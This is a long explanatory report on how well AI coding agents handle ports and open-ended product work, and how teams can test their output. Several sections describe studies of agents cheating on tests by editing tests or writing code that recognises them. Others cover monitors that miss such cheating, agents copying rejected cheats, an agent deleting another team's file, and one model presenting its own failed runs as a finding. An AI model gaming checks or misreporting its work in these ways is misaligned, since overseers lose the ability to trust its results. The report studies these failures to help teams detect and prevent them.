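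The gap is also a poor measure of a program's overall quality. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and one that passes 100% of the visible tests and 80% of the held-out ones has a larger gap than the discarded compiler. A team deciding whether to accept a program should look at the held-out pass rate itself.

### How often agents cheat on tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating separately from honest failure by giving agents tests that no correct program could pass. It takes tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. For the duration function, the instructions might define "1h30m" as 5,400 seconds while a test requires 5,401. Agents are supposed to follow the instructions, so any pass counts as cheating. An honest agent would fail the test and perhaps point out the conflict.

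GPT-5 passed the tests on 76% of SWE-bench tasks that had been made impossible by changing one expected result, but on only 2.9% of similar tasks made from shorter, single-file problems. On SWE-bench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to, while others wrote code that behaved differently when a test ran it.

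Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, whereas SpecBench found smaller gaps for stronger models. These results are compatible because ability helps an agent make features work together, which reduces the SpecBench gap, but also helps it find a way past an impossible test. Newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so training can evidently counteract this tendency.

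These percentages are most relevant when a test is wrong, as audits have found many SWE-bench tests to be, or when an honest solution is too hard for the agent. They do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Agents may therefore be most likely to cheat on the hardest parts of a large job, where the team most needs to check their work.

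The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the percentage of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs.

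Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers much more than software tests. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using. The rates therefore can't be compared with those from ImpossibleBench or used to measure how much models have improved since 2025, but they do show that the choice of model matters a great deal. Even a low rate can matter in a long project. Carlini's compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, so a rate of 0.8% would mean cheating in about 16 of them.

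### Held-out tests and fresh inputs

Held-out tests are the most direct protection against an agent that fits its code to the visible ones. The memorising compiler passed none of them. In ImpossibleBench, hiding all the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks because they lost useful feedback. A team can avoid much of that loss by showing the agent some tests and holding out the rest.

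The held-out tests should differ in kind from the visible ones. If a team splits a suite randomly, the hidden half will expose a program that memorised the visible half. But if the whole suite consists of single-feature tests, neither half will show whether the features work together. The hidden tests also become less useful each time the team sends the agent back to fix a failure they exposed.

Scores on held-out tests don't prove whether an agent cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) made cheating easy on short programming problems and compared ways of detecting it. Held-out tests improved detection only slightly, while a language model judge worked very well in clear cases. Held-out tests are still useful when accepting a program, because the team also has to find honest mistakes. But they don't show whether an agent found the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look,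 which NIST, the US standards agency, calls "solution contamination". This problem mostly affects benchmarks rather than ports.

A team with a reference implementation can also run differential tests on inputs generated after the agent has finished. A table of stored answers fails these tests because it has no entries for the new inputs. The team must run the new program where it cannot call the old one, as in MirrorCode.

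Fresh inputs are only as varied as the script that generates them. A query generator that never combines a join with a grouping would miss the fault in the SQL database, however many queries it produced. If the agent has been repairing faults found with one generator, the team can use a different one for the final check, as Regehr did with Carlini's compiler.

### Protected tests and permission to stop

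A simple precaution is to let the agent read and run the tests but not change them, and to score its final code with a clean copy. Zhong and colleagues found that this stopped agents from passing by editing tests and preserved their performance on solvable tasks. It was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. But read-only access can't stop an agent from writing code that recognises a test. In Thaman's benchmark, simple protections for the agents' working environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

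Porting software sometimes requires legitimate changes to tests, as with Bun's deeply nested settings file. If agents cannot edit tests, a person has to approve each change. This takes time, but it also creates a short list of the places where the definition of correct behaviour has changed.

Clearer instructions can also reduce cheating. On impossible versions of short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain if a test contradicted the instructions. The same strict wording reduced o3's rate only to 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time under strict instructions.

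Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a way to end the task and ask for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with little loss on solvable tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. This suggests that a harness that requires an agent to continue until every test passes may encourage some of the cheating. If the agent can stop and ask for help, someone on the team has to answer, so the team loses some of the convenience of unattended work.

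### Reviewing the code and the agent's record

Reviewers can find faults that no test covers, such as database features that share no information about columns. They can't closely read hundreds of thousands of lines, but they can concentrate on changed tests, odd special cases, stubs like those in the Bun port, and the connections between major parts.

Automated review is cheaper but misses much of the cheating in complicated projects. Language models that monitored the ImpossibleBench agents detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. For the same reason, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds.

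Cheating is even harder to detect in long records. In October, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) described Meta's HackBench, a set of 169 records of research agents at work, most with cheating that the researchers inserted. The records average 264 commands, of which typically only one is a cheat. Claude Opus 5 was the best of the tested models at identifying the cheating commands, with an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100, a measure that combines the share of flagged commands that were really cheating with the share of cheating commands that the model flagged. Traps can catch some cheats with less effort, but only the kinds that their designer anticipated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) puts detectable opportunities to cheat into coding tasks, so that a program can record when an agent uses one.

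Having an agent review its own work is less dependable. In the earlier graphics-chip experiment, SpecBench had agents check their work for signs of cheating. When they did this after a random 15% of steps, the share of tasks with reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 61.5%, but it did not fall when they checked after 10% or 20% of steps. On a second set of tasks, checking after each improvement raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

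Rejecting a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it if they can still see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, using six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those who saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. A team should therefore remove rejected cheats from the shared record, including the notes. Agents could also pick up a cheat from a list of failed approaches, like those the agents kept in Carlini's project.

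## Why open-ended product work is harder to delegate

Held-out tests and fresh inputs can expose a program that only passes its visible tests, but somebody has to know what the program should do. If a company asks an agent to "make it easier for users to enter durations", nobody knows that yet. Before anyone can test the result, somebody has to decide:

- Which users to help. A person who sets forty timers a day wants fewer keystrokes, while one who opens the program twice a year wants to see which formats it accepts.
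- What counts as easier. The company could count keystrokes, rejected entries, wrong timers or complaints, and a change that improves one of these may worsen another.
- What may break. Other programs may depend on the current behaviour, such as a script that expects the function to reject "1:30".
- When to stop. A port can stop when its outputs match the old program's, but a form for entering durations can always become a little easier to use.

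Suppose the program rejects 60 of every 1,000 durations people type, and 40 of those 60 look like "1:30". An agent makes the program read "1:30" as an hour and a half, so rejections fall from 60 to 20. But if 10 of those 40 people meant ninety seconds, their timers now ring 88 and a half minutes late. Before the change, they saw an error message and typed the duration again. Whether the new version is better depends on whether the company counts rejections or wrong timers.

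An agent working unattended on open-ended product work has to guess what the company would have decided. If a request leaves ten decisions open and the agent guesses each one correctly 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. Its wrong guesses don't make any tests fail, so it can't use test failures to find its mistakes as it could when porting a program.

### No right answer to compare with

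The agent can't use the old function to decide what "1:30" should mean, because the company wants to change its current behaviour. The agent can write tests for its own decisions, but those tests only show that the program does what the agent decided.

Agents can make this kind of mistake outside product work too. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The mistake looked like a result, whereas in a port a mismatch with the old program would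 have pointed to it.

The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic with access to many earlier ones in Epoch AI's style, it included too much information. Epoch AI would have rejected every result or asked for revisions. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two newer models and four others also fell short of the employee standard.

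Eleven tasks at one research organisation are too few to estimate how agents would perform in other workplaces, and most of the tasks are not software development. The difference between defined and open-ended tasks is still relevant because the same models attempted both kinds of task for the same organisation, under the same kind of grading.

### Requirements that arrive during the work

People often find out what they want by using an early version. After a week with the new duration field, someone may notice that users paste times from a calendar, or that most only want to repeat yesterday's timer. The specification then grows over dozens of requests, and the agent has to track which earlier decisions still apply.

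Yan, Chen and Zhang measured part of this difficulty in *When the Specification Emerges* (March 2026). They divided the methods in 20 recent machine-learning papers into 371 components that a grader could look for in code. For each paper, a language model wrote about 60 coding requests that began with a vague idea and gradually revealed the method. Claude Code and Codex each built every method twice, once from the series of requests and once from the full paper in a single prompt.

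Another language model graded each component from 0, if no code attempted it, to 4, if the code closely matched the design. On a sample of 120 grades, it agreed exactly with one human grader 92% of the time and with another 87% of the time. The researchers also measured how well the parts fitted together, as the share of functions and other items offered by separate modules that the final program really used. The overall score gives both measures equal weight:

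score = ½ × (mean grade ÷ 4) + ½ × (share of items used)

| | Mean grade | Share of items used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, full paper | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Claude Code, gradual requests | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Codex, full paper | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |
| Codex, gradual requests | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |

When requests came gradually, Claude Code's score was 22% lower and Codex's was 13% lower. Nearly all of Codex's loss and about two-thirds of Claude Code's came from parts that the final program did not use. In one run, the agent correctly wrote a module that updated three kinds of data. When it later assembled the whole model, it used a simpler version it had written instead, which omitted one of the updates.

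The agents' own tests did not reveal the problem. Pass rates on those tests had little relation to the scores, presumably because an agent that has lost track of a requirement doesn't test for it.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing. The paper describes the whole method, but the requests stated only about two-thirds of the components and left the agent to infer the rest, so some of the loss may come from vaguer instructions. The experiment was also easier than product work in one respect. Every series of requests led to a design that the researchers had chosen in advance, whereas a real company may change its mind about the design after seeing what users do.

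Yan and colleagues also tried a remedy called ProjectGuard, which records design decisions and the code's structure outside the agent's session. Before each request, it gives the agent a short summary of what matters for the next change. This raised Claude Code's mean grade to 3.000, recovering 90% of the loss, and increased the number of components with full marks from 118 to 181. Much of the damage was evidently due to poor record-keeping, which a harness can improve, but no record can include a requirement that nobody has thought of yet.

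### Feedback that takes weeks

To find out whether the new duration field is easier to use, the company could run an A/B test, in which half of the users get the old version and half get the new one. Suppose 5% of new users give up before they manage to set a timer, and the company hopes to reduce this to 4%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of users needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

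The constant 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions are equally good. For each version, n is about 6,700, so the company needs about 13,500 users in total. If 2,000 new people try the timer each week, one comparison takes nearly seven weeks, and the company can do seven or eight a year. By contrast, an agent with a one-minute test suite can check its work hundreds of times a day.

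The result is also much less specific than a failed test, which can show the input and the wrong output. If 4.8% of people give up on the new version, the company doesn't know whether they disliked the buttons, misread the error message or never wanted a timer. If the agent changed both the buttons and the error message, the company would need more weeks to separate their effects.

Smaller differences take far longer to detect, because halving the difference to half a percentage point roughly quadruples the number of users the company needs. Agents are effective on ports because they steadily accumulate small improvements, but such improvements are almost impossible to measure this way unless the product has an enormous number of users.

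Asking a few people to try both versions is quicker than running the A/B test. They can also explain what confused them, which the test doesn't show, but five people may easily disagree with the next five.

### Changes that pass their tests but need more work

Tests of what a program does can't measure how easily other programmers can read, maintain and extend its code, as was the case with the C compiler that Lattner reviewed.

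In August 2025, METR compared automatic scores with manual review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests that accompanied the original developer's solution. Its solutions passed those tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

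METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions and found none that a project could merge (accept into its code) without more work. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests. Of these four, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, two had other code quality problems, and one got the central function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair these four, about a third of the time the original developers took for the whole task.

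The result sounds worse than it is because the sample was small, the two projects have unusually high standards, and METR used a basic harness. Even if half of all the agent's test-passing solutions had been ready to merge, a sample of four would have had a 6% chance of containing none. The study shows that passing the tests and being ready to merge can be very different, but not how often they differ.

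METR followed it with a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by agents. The changes addressed 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

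The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so that a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

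The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 human-written changes. The true approval rate for such changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so a raw rate of 34% could become anything from 42% to 62% after adjustment. METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty. But the gap between test pass rates and maintainer approval rates appeared in all three projects, and it was larger without the adjustment, at 35 percentage points.

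Maintainers rejected changes for reasons including poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem. Weak tests therefore explain some of the gap, and better tests could close that part. The rest depends on what maintainers will accept, and the 68% figure indicates how unreliable a single verdict is. If good code is rejected about a third of the time, rejections are a poor guide to what an agent should change.

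METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. In other ways the study was lenient. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which were a problem in all four test-passing solutions in 2025, and the human-written changes averaged only about 17 lines. The two studies are too different to show how much agents improved in between.

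Ordinary tests can also miss security problems. Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that Claude Fable 5.1 passed the functional tests on 87.2% of the tasks in a security company's benchmark, but the security tests on only 37.4%. That was still the best result on the company's leaderboard.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test whether a change is fit to merge by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, because the agent is supposed to infer some of what the maintainer wants.

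Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, including less serious ones such as readability. An average of 49% could therefore mean perfect solutions to 49% of the tasks, or solutions to 70% of them that each score 70%, with zero on the rest.

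Programs check as many of the criteria as possible. One check runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passed before the change can't show that the change works. Other checks limit which files the agent may alter and how many lines it may add. If a good solution uses different function names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit. Language models also judge style and design from written instructions.

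Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, is harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files, and each task has more blockers. It also puts more weight on "thoroughness", which means meeting requirements that the instructions don't state but that an agent could work out from the code. For instance, if someone reports a bug in one function and a similar function has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

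| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Cognition's SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in its comparison. The models' scores were close on version 1.1 but far apart on 2.0, where Kimi K3's score fell by 26.5 points and Opus 5.5's by only 9.1. Unstated requirements may explain the gap, but the new tasks are also larger and come from more projects, so the scores alone can't confirm this.

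Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates that version "Not enough info". Cognition's own model scored low on version 2.0, which is at least some evidence that the company did not design that version to favor it.

Even the solutions that maintainers had accepted were not always reliable. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because a closer review found small faults. One of the original changes contained a security vulnerability, which an agent discovered during an automated audit.

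### Design choices that cause trouble later

One FrontierCode task shows that two programs can behave identically and still differ in quality. The agent has to write a function called LOG_WARNING that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it everywhere the program prints a warning. The maintainer wanted every line of a multi-line warning to go through the function, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to the error stream.

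Users see the same text with both versions. But if the team later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the maintainer's version will send whole warnings to the file, while Opus 4.8's version will send only the first line of each long warning and leave the rest on the screen. A test written today can't detect this problem by checking the output, because the output is still correct.

A mistake in the duration field could be harder to fix. An agent might store every duration as a number of seconds, which is simple and works for "1h30m", "90 minutes" and "1:30". A year later, the company wants to let people set a reminder for "1 month", which has no fixed number of seconds. It also wants to show people their durations as they typed them, but the database contains only "5400". The team can change the format for new entries, but it has lost the original text of millions of old ones.

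Delay makes such mistakes hard to learn from. An agent can easily connect a test failure to an edit it made a minute earlier, but a design choice may not cause trouble until 200 changes later. By then, much of the program may depend on it, and the agent may have kept no record of its reasons. Delay also makes it hard to train models to design well, because developers would have to continue a project long enough to see what a design made easy or hard, or else rely on an expert's prediction, before rewarding the model.

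Carlini's compiler may be an example, since new features kept breaking old ones towards the end of the project. A port carries less of this risk because the old design has already been through years of changes, and a team that copies it, as Bun's did, at least knows its faults.

### The case that the gap is closing

Models are getting better at the parts of the work that require judgement. In METR's 2026 study, most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. The approval rate across all models also rose over time, though apparently by 9.6 percentage points a year less than their test scores. METR considers the evidence for this difference weak, and the difference was much smaller among models that were the best at their release. The study includes no model newer than Sonnet 4.5, and Greenblatt's complaint about agents' poor taste is also based on older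 models.

Epoch AI had to remove a task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its own work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen to other tasks as models reach the required standard. On this view, a model that scores 65% may have made a lot of progress even if a company gains little from it, because somebody still has to check and repair the results. The company gains much more once the results are reliably good enough.

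Users also report that the models need less supervision. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, calls Claude Fable 5 the first model he would trust to leave running overnight. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions testimonials that praise Claude Mythos 5.2 for understanding what users intend. Alberti's comment and the testimonials both come from Anthropic's marketing, and Mowshowitz thinks an AI wrote the testimonials, so they are much weaker evidence than the maintainers' reviews. Cognition also uses its agent for codebase migrations, which are closer to ports than to product design.

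Partial checks can replace some of the missing ones. A log of past use might show what people typed after the program rejected "1:30". If 30 of the 40 then typed "1h30m" and the other 10 typed "90s", the company knows what they meant without running a seven-week experiment. An agent could replay the log against every version it writes and count how many people would have got the timer they wanted. The log can't show how people would use a button that didn't exist at the time.

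Language models can grade work that no program can. In Yan and colleagues' study, humans agreed with each other 88% of the time, and the model grader agreed with each human about as often. METR suggested in 2025 that if such graders work well enough to train models on, the gap between test scores and full reviews may not be a lasting barrier. This evidence is strongest for grading against a detailed description. Yan and colleagues' grader was told exactly which component to look for, and FrontierCode's graders follow instructions that an expert spent days refining. A model asked whether a duration field is "easy to use" has no such description to grade against.

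Much product work also consists of smaller jobs that resemble ports. Once the company has chosen which formats to accept, it can write them down with examples and hand the programming to an agent. The old function remains the reference for every string it already accepts. If the company wants the website's new field in its phone app too, the website becomes the reference implementation for the app.

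Suppose such pieces take up 80% of the hours in a project, and agents do them in a tenth of the time. The project then takes 28% as long as before, so the company finishes it 3.6 times faster without delegating the open-ended part. Even if the agents took no time, the company could finish at most five times faster, because people would still need the other 20% of the hours to decide what to build and judge the result.

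### A difference of kind or of degree

Ports also face most of these obstacles, but to a lesser degree. Bun's team had to decide what to do about the deeply nested settings file, some regressions were discovered only after weeks of use, and the thousands of unsafe blocks did not show up in any test. A port still leaves some decisions open, but far fewer than a redesign does, and feedback on most of them comes much faster.

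Product work can also have a clear measure of success. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark released in December by researchers at Berkeley. They removed the code for the main contribution of 48 computer-science papers and gave agents five hours to write something that worked better, without internet access or the original code. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the tasks. Nobody told it which method to use, so an open choice of method does not by itself put a task out of reach, but the goal was fixed and a program could measure success.

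Choosing the goal is harder to treat as a matter of degree. In the example at the start, accepting "1:30" prevents 40 rejections and causes 10 wrong timers. The new version is better only if a wrong timer is less than four times as bad as a rejection. More data would make both counts more precise, but wouldn't show how bad a wrong timer is compared with a rejection. That depends on what the company wants its product to be good at, so a timer for boiling eggs and a timer for giving medicine could need opposite decisions even if their logs were the same.

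Companies routinely delegate product decisions to human employees. A new designer doesn't know how the company weighs competing goals, but learns this from its earlier decisions and from talking to customers, and asks a manager when the answer is unclear and the stakes are high. If a model could predict the manager's choices as well as a good designer does, the company would have the same reasons to trust it with those decisions, though the question of who is responsible when the model is wrong would remain.

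None of the benchmarks measures this ability directly. FrontierCode comes closest because its agents have to infer what a maintainer would want, but they can find plenty of evidence of a maintainer's coding preferences in the existing code. The duration function contains no evidence of how much its owners mind a late timer. An agent that noticed the ambiguity could ask them before it started, and they could answer in a minute.

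## Creating a reference or tests where none exist

Once the owners of the duration function have decided that "1:30" means an hour and a half, an agent can turn their answer into a test within seconds. Finding a source of right answers is harder than writing the tests. That source might be an old program, a general rule, a second program or a person who decides.

### Recording an old program's outputs

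If an old program has few tests, a team can run it on many inputs and store the results as snapshot tests. Creating them takes little more than computer time, and they work even if nobody remembers why the program behaves as it does. However, they miss any case that wasn't recorded, and they record existing bugs as expected behavior.

Armin Ronacher relied on snapshots to port MiniJinja, his program for filling in text templates, from Rust to Go. As he recounts in *Porting MiniJinja to Go With an Agent*, the Rust version already had files of templates and their expected outputs. The agent wrote Go software that read those files directly, so nobody had to translate the tests. The agent worked for about ten hours, the last seven without supervision, and cost $60. Ronacher spent about 45 minutes on it.

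The agent chose a different internal design from the Rust version's, which could still match the snapshots because they record only outputs. It also gave up on all the tests that check whether faulty templates produce errors, because the Go version could not reproduce the Rust error messages exactly. Ronacher told it to compare the messages loosely instead. Without those tests, the port could have passed all the others while accepting templates that it should reject.

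Ronacher concluded that a good test suite "might actually be worth more than the code". An agent can now rewrite the code in another language overnight, but versions in different languages will diverge unless they share tests. He added that generating tests with good coverage is getting easier too.

*Starlark in Python* is the project page of another AI port. Starlark is a small configuration language, and the project ported it from the Java version that ships with the build tool Bazel. The project copied Bazel's conformance tests verbatim, and all but four of the test files pass. The page explains the exceptions, such as the Java version counting many emoji as two characters where the Python version counts one, a choice the language's specification leaves open. The project also runs selected programs through a separate Go version and compares the outputs. These tests provide little evidence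 about security, and the page warns that nobody has reviewed the port extensively.

Much less information is available about a clone of the GnuCOBOL compiler. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reported from a software retreat in May that one group had built it in three days, in 70,000 lines of Rust. Fowler did not know how good GnuCOBOL's own tests were, but pointed out that a team with access to an existing program can build a test suite from it. The retreat's rules kept the group anonymous. Fowler gives no test results, so the report is evidence of how quickly agents can produce such a clone, but not of how well it works.

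Recordings of a whole program's output can reveal a fault without showing where it is. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes Syzygy, a system that runs the original C program, records what individual functions receive and return, and turns these records into tests for the Rust version of each function. Jain and collaborators used it to translate Zopfli, a Google compression library with 3,000 lines of C, and checked the result against the original on a million inputs.

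### Generating inputs by fuzzing

Fuzzing, which Bun's team used to look for crashes, often produces inputs by making small changes to valid ones. From "1h30m" a fuzzer might make "1h30", "1hh30m" and "-1h30m", which few people would think to record. If the old program still runs, it can supply the expected output for each input. ProgramBench got its hidden tests in roughly this way.

Automatically generated tests can find mistakes that careful human testers miss. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), language models wrote formal statements of what a function's output must satisfy. The researchers checked these statements with hand-written tests that covered every branch of the code. Of the Claude 3.7 statements that passed, 32 (9.6%) failed when the researchers added automatically generated tests.

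Without an old program to compare against, fuzzing detects little except crashes, endless loops and memory errors. A duration function that returns 90 for "1h30m" causes none of these, so a fuzzer could run it for a week without reporting a problem.

### Rules that every answer must obey

When nobody can list the right answers, a tester may still be able to state a property that all of them must have. In property-based testing, the computer generates thousands of random inputs and checks that each output has the property. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of a sorting function, where no item in the result may be smaller than the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this rule, so the tester must also require that the result contain the same items as the input.

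Converting a duration from seconds to text and back should return the original number. This is a useful test, but it can pass when both conversions share an error. If both treat an hour as 3,000 seconds, the first turns 5,400 seconds into "1h40m" and the second turns "1h40m" back into 5,400.

Agents may also invent rules. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had a language model write sets of properties for small functions. The properties caught 28 of 30 bugs, but two of the 15 sets rejected a correct program for reading Roman numerals because the model had assumed that "IIII" must cause an error. The specification allowed "IIII", so an agent that trusted those tests would have changed working code to satisfy them.

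Metamorphic testing compares the program's outputs for related inputs. A tester can check that "13m7h" gives the same number of seconds as "7h13m", and that "14h26m" gives twice as many, without knowing what the number should be. The method is most useful when the right answer is very hard to work out. A tester may not know the shortest route across a country, but closing a road should never make that route shorter. The method misses faults that affect both outputs in the same way. For example, a program that wrongly counts 3,000 seconds in an hour would still pass a test that "2h" gives twice as many seconds as "1h".

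### Writing a slow and simple version first

A team can also create its own reference implementation. Suppose the timer program should warn people about overlapping timers. The obvious method compares every pair, which takes 190 comparisons for 20 timers but about 500 billion for a million. A faster version might sort the timers first and track which are still running, but it is easier to get wrong. The team can write the slow version, check it by hand, and compare its output with the fast version's on thousands of random sets of 20 timers.

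LiveCodeBench, a benchmark in Jain's thesis, works similarly. It pairs a reference solution for each programming problem with a program that generates inputs, so researchers can produce new tests whenever they want.

The slow version has to be much easier to get right than the fast one, which is true of many calculations but not of most user interfaces. The slow version also can't check the fast one on inputs too large for the slow one to handle. And if the owners never said whether a timer that ends at 3:00 overlaps one that starts at 3:00, both versions may contain the same wrong guess.

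### Writing the specification before the code

The owners can avoid such guesses by writing down their decisions before anyone writes code. Haeri and Ghelichi measured how much this helps. They gave language models short requests for eight small functions, and each request left out some unusual case. Of the 48 resulting programs, 30 had bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests for every program and repaired the programs that failed. Hidden tests determined whether each final program was correct.

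| What the test writer received | Bugs caught, out of 30 | Programs correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No tests written | – | 38% |
| The request | 0 | 38% |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 | 42% |
| The request and an instruction to test unusual cases | 18 | 60% |
| The request and a list of rules | 30 | 100% |

The rules unsurprisingly helped, since they contained information that the request lacked. Writing more tests hardly made up for missing rules. The format of the rules mattered little, since a test writer who got them as a plain paragraph still caught 27 bugs.

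One of the later tasks was to format durations, with a rule that units equal to zero are left out. Test writers who had seen only the request, and not the rule, expected "1h 0m 0s" instead of "1h". Repairs then made the programs match these tests, so none of the final programs was correct. When the test writers had also seen the rule, all of the final programs were correct.

A specification can be incomplete or wrong. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from five of the tasks, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 bugs. When they added a false rule instead, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of the 87 tests had a wrong expected answer.

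Most of the effort is in people making decisions and checking that the document reflects them. One way to reduce it, included in Fowler's notes from the retreat, is to have a language model interview an expert about a long specification, one question at a time.

### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

Suppose nobody tells the agent what "1:30" means, and it assumes ninety seconds. It writes code that returns 90 and a test that expects 90, and the test passes. It can add a hundred more tests, such as one that expects 135 for "2:15", and they will all pass because they are based on the same misunderstanding.

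Language models write tests that catch fewer faults when they have seen the faulty code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five language models had written for standard programming problems, and had the models write tests for them. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from only the problem description detected about 25%. Prompting the models to reason step by step or check their own tests did not close the gap. In a related experiment, *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that tests written from buggy code confirmed the bug more often than they exposed it.

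Even 25% is low, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately kept the faults that were hardest to detect, and the models were mostly small. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that its test suites detected at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had a written description and inputs that triggered the faults. The difficulty was apparently working out the right output. Haeri and Ghelichi's much better results came from small tasks with rules that spelled out the unusual cases.

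Agents may not use their own tests mainly as checks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that the test files agents wrote on SWE-bench Verified contained more commands to print values than checks that the values were right. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files changed the number of solved tasks by at most 13 out of 500, which was not statistically significant. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so this does not mean that testing in general was useless.

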